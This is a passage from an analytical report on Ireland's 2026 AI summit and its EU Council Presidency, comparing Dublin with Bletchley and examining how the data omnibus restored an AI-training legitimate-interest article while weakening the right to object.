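Skills, collaboration and governance ran across all three, with governance described as "a competitiveness advantage".

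The government was open about wanting to promote Ireland. Its *International AI Summit 2026* page advertised that eight leading providers of foundational AI models had their main EU base in the country. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Harnessing AI* announcement, months before the event, Smyth hoped the summit would establish Ireland as "the go-to hub for the next generation of technology". The department's later *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* projected 1,500 delegates.

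In September the summit website listed 24 speakers besides the Irish hosts. Two were EU commissioners and the other 22 were company executives, including OpenAI's chief financial officer and the chief executives of Qualcomm and Ryanair. The list included no academics, trade unionists or campaigners. Carolan (2026) reported in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that the organisers added one union representative in the weeks before the event, after Irish lawmakers had challenged the minister about the lack of worker representation.

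### What the speakers said

Martin opened the summit by arguing that Ireland needed to embrace AI without "compromising on our core values". He promised that AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service, urged critics to focus on the positives and announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Public sector workers were on strike over pay that day, and some were picketing near the venue.

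Smyth spoke mostly about the skills, infrastructure, research and investment that businesses need to adopt AI. She also wanted "responsible and human-centric AI", so that people could enjoy its benefits without "needing to worry" about harm (Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026)). The day before, she had called human oversight "incredibly important" and pointed to €150 million for training workers in AI and digital skills (Anglo Celt's *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026)).

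Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, set out her plan for Europe to become an "AI continent" and promoted its investment in AI factories. She ended with Seamus Heaney's poem "Digging", in which he compares his pen to his father's spade, and told the audience that AI would be this generation's tool.

At the Dublin summit, a co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots" of AI's potential for harm, and Virkkunen said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Their concerns differed somewhat, since the co-founder's phrase suggests worse to come, while a loss of trust also makes it harder to get businesses to adopt AI.

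### The Cabinet committee and the Dublin Declaration

The day before the summit, Martin was due to bring his ministers a plan for a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. It would deal with both the regulation of AI and its effects, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). Smyth, the minister of state for AI, is also responsible for trade promotion, in a department that works to attract investment. A committee under the Taoiseach could give more weight to concerns other than trade and investment, although neither it nor the workplace forum is a safety body like Britain's testing institute.

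The summit also produced the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the declaration has six points of agreement. Smyth signed for Ireland, but Italy and Spain did not sign. The signatories promised to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data.

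The pledge on dependencies is hard to reconcile with Ireland's own economy. Boran (2026) observed in a critical column, *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, that the signatories never defined sovereignty or named the country on which Europe depends. A KPMG report for the enterprise department found that 88 per cent of Ireland's data centre capacity was in very large "hyperscale" facilities on nine sites, and gave Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of operators. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require such companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Dublin.

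When Smyth signed a European declaration on digital sovereignty in November 2025, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment stressed that sovereignty did not mean isolation or protectionism. On this view, Europe can keep buying from American companies as long as it understands the risks and can choose otherwise. The position is coherent, but it requires realistic alternatives and someone to assess the risks. KPMG's report explicitly excluded risks to national security and digital sovereignty.

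### Reception and the November meetings

Protesters outside the summit objected to AI's environmental, social and military effects and to the shortage of independent speakers inside. Several delegates told Carolan they saw the day as mostly a national branding exercise. Smyth introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Microsoft president Brad Smith. The government spent €341,000 from its Presidency budget on the event, but did not disclose what two other state agencies contributed. In an editorial that day, The Irish Times (2026) asked who controlled the machines and called the questions about AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential".

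Safety was more prominent a month later, when EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the meeting as the first of its kind. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The agenda covered how Europe could build an AI industry and still develop the technology responsibly (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI (Burne, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, 2026).

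Four days before that meeting, nine countries and nine companies had signed a declaration in Paris. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information on serious incidents. The developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also committed to having ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Ireland as a signatory. Martin had endorsed similar aims in New York in the September call, which five of the nine countries had also signed. Ireland's absence is weak evidence of reluctance, because France, Finland and the Netherlands were the only EU members to sign.

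### Bletchley and Dublin compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Dublin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated subject | Safety of frontier AI | Europe's competitiveness |
| Misuse of AI | A session of its own | No strand |
| Unpredictable advances | A session of its own | New capabilities presented as an opportunity |
| Loss of control | A session of its own | No strand |
| Effects on society | A session on risks | Benefits to sectors, changes to work |
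| Governance | Sessions on what developers, governments and scientists should do | A theme across the strands, as a competitive advantage |
| Infrastructure and energy | No session | One of three strands |
| Size | About 150 people | 1,500 projected |

The Bletchley and Dublin programmes differ greatly, even on the subjects they share. The Bletchley programme presented frontier models as the source of the danger, while the Irish enterprise department listed them among Dublin's "transformative opportunities". The wider summit series moved in the same direction, with innovation and inclusion joining safety in Seoul and development becoming central in Paris.

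Ireland's own priorities stayed the same across the summits in the table, though the agendas changed. Britain wrote the Bletchley agenda, and Ireland was a guest. Irish officials had been arguing for light regulation and AI investment since 2020, so a summit about competitiveness fitted what they already wanted. Ireland has been willing to sign safety declarations that other governments organised, but it chose business when it could set the subject itself. It could have built on the safety measures Martin had endorsed three weeks before the summit, but none of them (independent testing, incident reporting and a possible international institution) was among the summit's three strands.

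## Chairing the Council in 2026

When Ireland took the chair of the Council on 1 July 2026, it gained control over the drafts that other governments negotiate, which it had lacked as one vote among 27. The clearest example of its use of that control is a clause on whether companies may train AI on people's personal data without asking them. The text Ireland inherited mentioned this only in an explanatory paragraph, but the version governments approved in October made it a binding article.

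### What Ireland promised

The government set out its plans in June in its *Policy Programme* (Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2026). Apart from the Dublin summit, three of these plans mattered most for AI and digital rules.

Ireland's most ambitious goal was to agree the Digital Omnibus with the Parliament by the end of 2026, the deadline in a roadmap that the Council, Commission and Parliament had accepted in April. Cyprus finished the AI omnibus just before Ireland's presidency started, so only the data omnibus remained. Ireland got the governments to agree a Council mandate on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But the Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Trilogues cannot start before then, so Ireland will miss the deadline. It is hard to blame Ireland for this,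 because the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

Ireland also promised a progress report on the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission wants the Act to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits, and to give public bodies a common approach to buying cloud services. Ireland has an interest in both parts because it is short of grid connections for new data centres, and the American cloud companies it hosts could lose public contracts if the rules favour European suppliers. A progress report is a modest promise because the chair only has to tell ministers how far the talks have got.

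In its remaining promise, the government wrote that it would be "advocating for a decision at EU level" on a "digital age of majority", the age from which children could use services such as social media without a parent's permission. Such open advocacy is unusual for a country that is supposed to be an honest broker, and the position Ireland took hurts social media firms based in Dublin. It is unclear how far either the cloud act or the age of majority had advanced by early December.

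### How the AI clause came back

Under the GDPR, anyone who uses personal data needs a legal ground for it. A company can ask for consent, which is impractical when it trains a model on billions of web pages, or it can rely on legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. The company makes this assessment itself, but a regulator or court can later reject it. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), AI developers already often rely on legitimate interest, but whether they may do so is disputed.

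To end the dispute, the Commission proposed in November 2025 adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would clarify when companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) summarises the article's safeguards, which include more transparency and an "unconditional right to object". The EU's data protection authorities thought the article unnecessary. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted more clarity on how to weigh the interests and how people could object, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

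| Date | Presidency | Where the text dealt with AI and legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Denmark | Article 88c, with its own list of safeguards |
| 15 April 2026 | Cyprus | No article |
| 21 May 2026 | Cyprus | New wording that AI may rely on legitimate interest |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyprus | Recital 33a only |
| 21 September 2026 (leak) | Ireland | Article 88bis |
| 21 October 2026 | Ireland | Article 88bis, in the Council mandate |

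Governments disagreed about the article from the start. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) digital rules* (2026) collects their comments from the spring. Czechia broadly supported the article, and Germany asked for more drafting. Estonia wanted it to cover only the development of AI, because so many activities could count as "operating" AI. Latvia worried about the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026).

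Cyprus dropped the article by mid-April, well before its last draft in June. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the decision as final, but five weeks later a new draft included language suggesting that AI developers and users could rely on legitimate interest (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*).

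By June that language was in recital 33a. A recital is a paragraph before the articles of a law that explains them. Judges use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital cannot create a right or a duty by itself. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), Cypriot officials gave their reasons for going no further:

- Most of the Commission's safeguards repeated duties already in the GDPR, and repeating them could confuse people about how the two laws fit together.
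- Several governments wanted to keep the GDPR neutral between technologies.
- A special article on AI could prejudge how companies and regulators weighed the interests in individual cases.
- Singling out one legal ground would suggest that it ranked above the others.

Germany rejected this. In comments from mid-June, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), it argued that the recital "only works in combination with the legal basis in Article 88c". It wanted the article restored without its last clause, probably meaning the unconditional right to object, which came at the end of the Commission's version. German officials also warned that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might complain to other EU leaders about the talks' lack of ambition. Czechia said restoring the article was "essential" before the Council could close its position.

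In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent in September, industry groups also called restoring a clear legal basis for AI their priority and complained that a recital left countries too much room to interpret the law differently.

On 21 September noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, published the leaked Irish draft and attacked what it called the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The draft restored the article, now numbered 88bis. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), many governments had already agreed to the idea, and Germany wanted to go further by also limiting people's rights to get information from AI companies and have false data corrected.

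The governments approved the mandate a month later, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, but noyb's *AI* (2026) lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. The two can be compatible, because Germany had asked for the article since at least June but also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and an assessment of how the new cookie rules would affect businesses.

### What changed between the texts

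Suppose a woman wrote about her divorce under her own name on a public forum in 2012, and a company in Dublin now wants to train a model on the forum's archive.

Under the Commission's proposal, the Irish draft and the mandate, the company could do this without her consent, even though she had never been its customer. All three cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it. ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the Irish draft gave this legal basis to "controllers and deployers", which could open data about pupils and teachers to such use.

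If she had also mentioned her depression, stricter rules would apply, because health is one of the GDPR's special categories of data. Under the mandate, the company could not deliberately collect such data and would have to delete any it found it had collected by accident. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Commission had proposed an exception of this kind and Cyprus had kept one, so Ireland did not introduce it.

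The sharpest disagreement is about whether the company would still have to weigh its interest in training against her interest in privacy. noyb wrote that under the Irish draft, companies would no longer need to do this case by case, and after the vote it wrote that the law would automatically assume their interest prevailed. Cornelißen reads the mandate as still requiring the weighing, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes it.

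Cornelißen's reading is more natural, because a company that relies on a legal ground has to meet its conditions, including the weighing. noyb's own argument is not fully consistent here, since its prediction that the weighing would favour AI in almost every case assumes that the weighing still happens. But that prediction is still a serious objection. A company could tell a regulator that lawmakers had considered AI training and specifically approved it as a legitimate interest. Cyprus gave a similar warning in June, when it wrote that an AI article might prejudge the result. So noyb exaggerates when it describes the use of data as almost unlimited, but it is probably right that the article would make decisions more favourable to companies.

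The right to object changed more clearly. Under the Commission's proposal, the woman could have stopped the company from using her post without giving a reason. The mandate refers instead to Article 21 of the GDPR. Under that article, she has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh hers. According to Cornelißen, the mandate applies this right whatever legal ground the company uses. That could help in some cases, but Article 21 already lets people object when a company relies on legitimate interest, so the reference gives her no new right.

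An unconditional right would also have had practical problems, because she would need to know that the company had her post, and removing its influence from a finished model is difficult. But it would have put her in a stronger position before training began, so on this point the Council's text is worse for her than the Commission's.

### The case against Ireland as chair

In July more than 50 academics signed an open letter asking Ireland to step aside from digital and tax files during its Presidency. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, and Johnny Ryan, a privacy campaigner at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, have also questioned whether Ireland can handle such files impartially. The basic argument is that Ireland has a conflict of interest because the state depends on a few American companies for tax and jobs, so it should not lead the drafting of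 laws that regulate them. This argument does not require proof of a particular favour, just as judges are asked to withdraw from cases involving companies whose shares they own even when nobody thinks they would take a bribe.

Submissions to the government's consultation before the Presidency gave the critics some support. In them, technology companies including Meta said what they hoped Ireland would do as chair. The submissions are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weak evidence of what Ireland did, since every government receives requests from lobbyists.

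Critics had more specific objections to the AI article. noyb stressed that the country chairing the Council was also the EU headquarters for most of the American and Chinese AI companies, and Schrems called the mandate the "biggest gift" governments had ever made to US Big Tech. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems had already warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI corporations. Companies of any nationality can use the AI article, but noyb argues that most European firms have neither the data nor the money to benefit as much. That seems right, at least for the largest general-purpose models. Czechia responded that its universities and industry wanted the article too.

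### How well the replies hold up

Ireland's defenders reply that a Presidency mostly works through an agenda it did not choose. Scott's comparison with a board meeting largely fits the data omnibus. The Commission proposed the AI article without an impact assessment. noyb also complained that governments bypassed the EU's data protection specialists, but Cyprus, which held the Presidency before Ireland, was already running the talks through a general group on simplification in January.

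However, this reply does not explain what happened after June. Ireland inherited a recital and presented the other governments with an article instead. It also led them to a text without the Commission's unconditional right to object. Neither change simply followed the Commission's agenda, and a chair that agreed with Cyprus could have defended the recital. McNamara, the Irish MEP who worked on the AI omnibus, wrote that responsibility for what came next for the EU's digital rules fell "in significant part" on Ireland.

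Defenders are on stronger ground when they point to the other governments. Germany and Czechia asked for the article while Cyprus was still in the chair, and Germany, the EU's largest country, was ready to take its complaint to the leaders. When a large state says it cannot accept a draft, a neutral chair has to look for a new one. Ireland made other changes that look like ordinary brokering:

- Germany and Sweden, with Danish support, wanted to treat pseudonymised data (data with names and other identifiers replaced) as non-personal for a recipient who could not identify anyone. The mandate contains a version of this, including their exception for companies that process data on someone else's behalf.
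- Czechia and Denmark wanted websites to need no consent to measure advertising based only on the page being viewed. The mandate allows it under conditions.
- The Commission wanted websites to wait six months before asking again for cookie consent. Germany said three months was enough. The mandate says four.

Ireland did not give business everything it wanted, either. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the mandate leaves the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, although some governments had wanted to narrow it. The concessions still mostly helped companies, because the governments threatening to hold out largely wanted more simplification. Ireland could therefore have produced much the same text whether it was acting as an honest broker or favouring the technology industry.

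The June documents do not establish that a majority supported the article before Ireland took over. Germany and Czechia backed it, but Cyprus cited several other countries that wanted no special rules for AI. In September noyb itself reported wide support for the article, and in October only three governments voted against the whole package. By then Ireland had either found an existing majority or built one. The vote does not show how many governments wanted the AI article and how many accepted it to get something else in the package.

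Ireland's comments from before its Presidency give a little more evidence about its motives. In the spring consultation, Czechia and Estonia discussed the AI article, but Ireland's entry in the first set of comments was about another law. The Commission planned to repeal rules that protect small businesses from online platforms, for instance by requiring platforms to give at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms. Most governments supported the repeal, but Ireland opposed it because small firms would lose protection and low-cost ways to settle disputes. This suggests that Ireland does not simply do what platforms want. It is weaker evidence of Ireland's views on AI training, which it may have expressed elsewhere.

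Defenders also argue that earlier Presidencies chaired files in which they had a stake. Ireland did so with the GDPR in 2013, as did Poland and Denmark when they promoted a pause in the AI Act. If a stake disqualified a country, few could chair anything important. But the precedents show only that the EU tolerates chairs that have a stake, and Ireland's is unusually concentrated in a few companies. Its regulator would also be the first to apply the AI article to many of the largest developers.

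If Ireland had stepped aside from the data omnibus, another chair would have faced the same German and Czech demands and would quite possibly have restored the article in some form. The critics' best evidence is therefore the weaker right to object. The Commission had proposed giving companies legal certainty and people a simple way to refuse, and a chair more worried about looking partial might have fought harder to keep both. Lithuania, which takes over in January 2027, will represent the Council when trilogues begin, but it will have to start from the mandate agreed under Ireland. The Parliament can still ask to restore the unconditional right to object.
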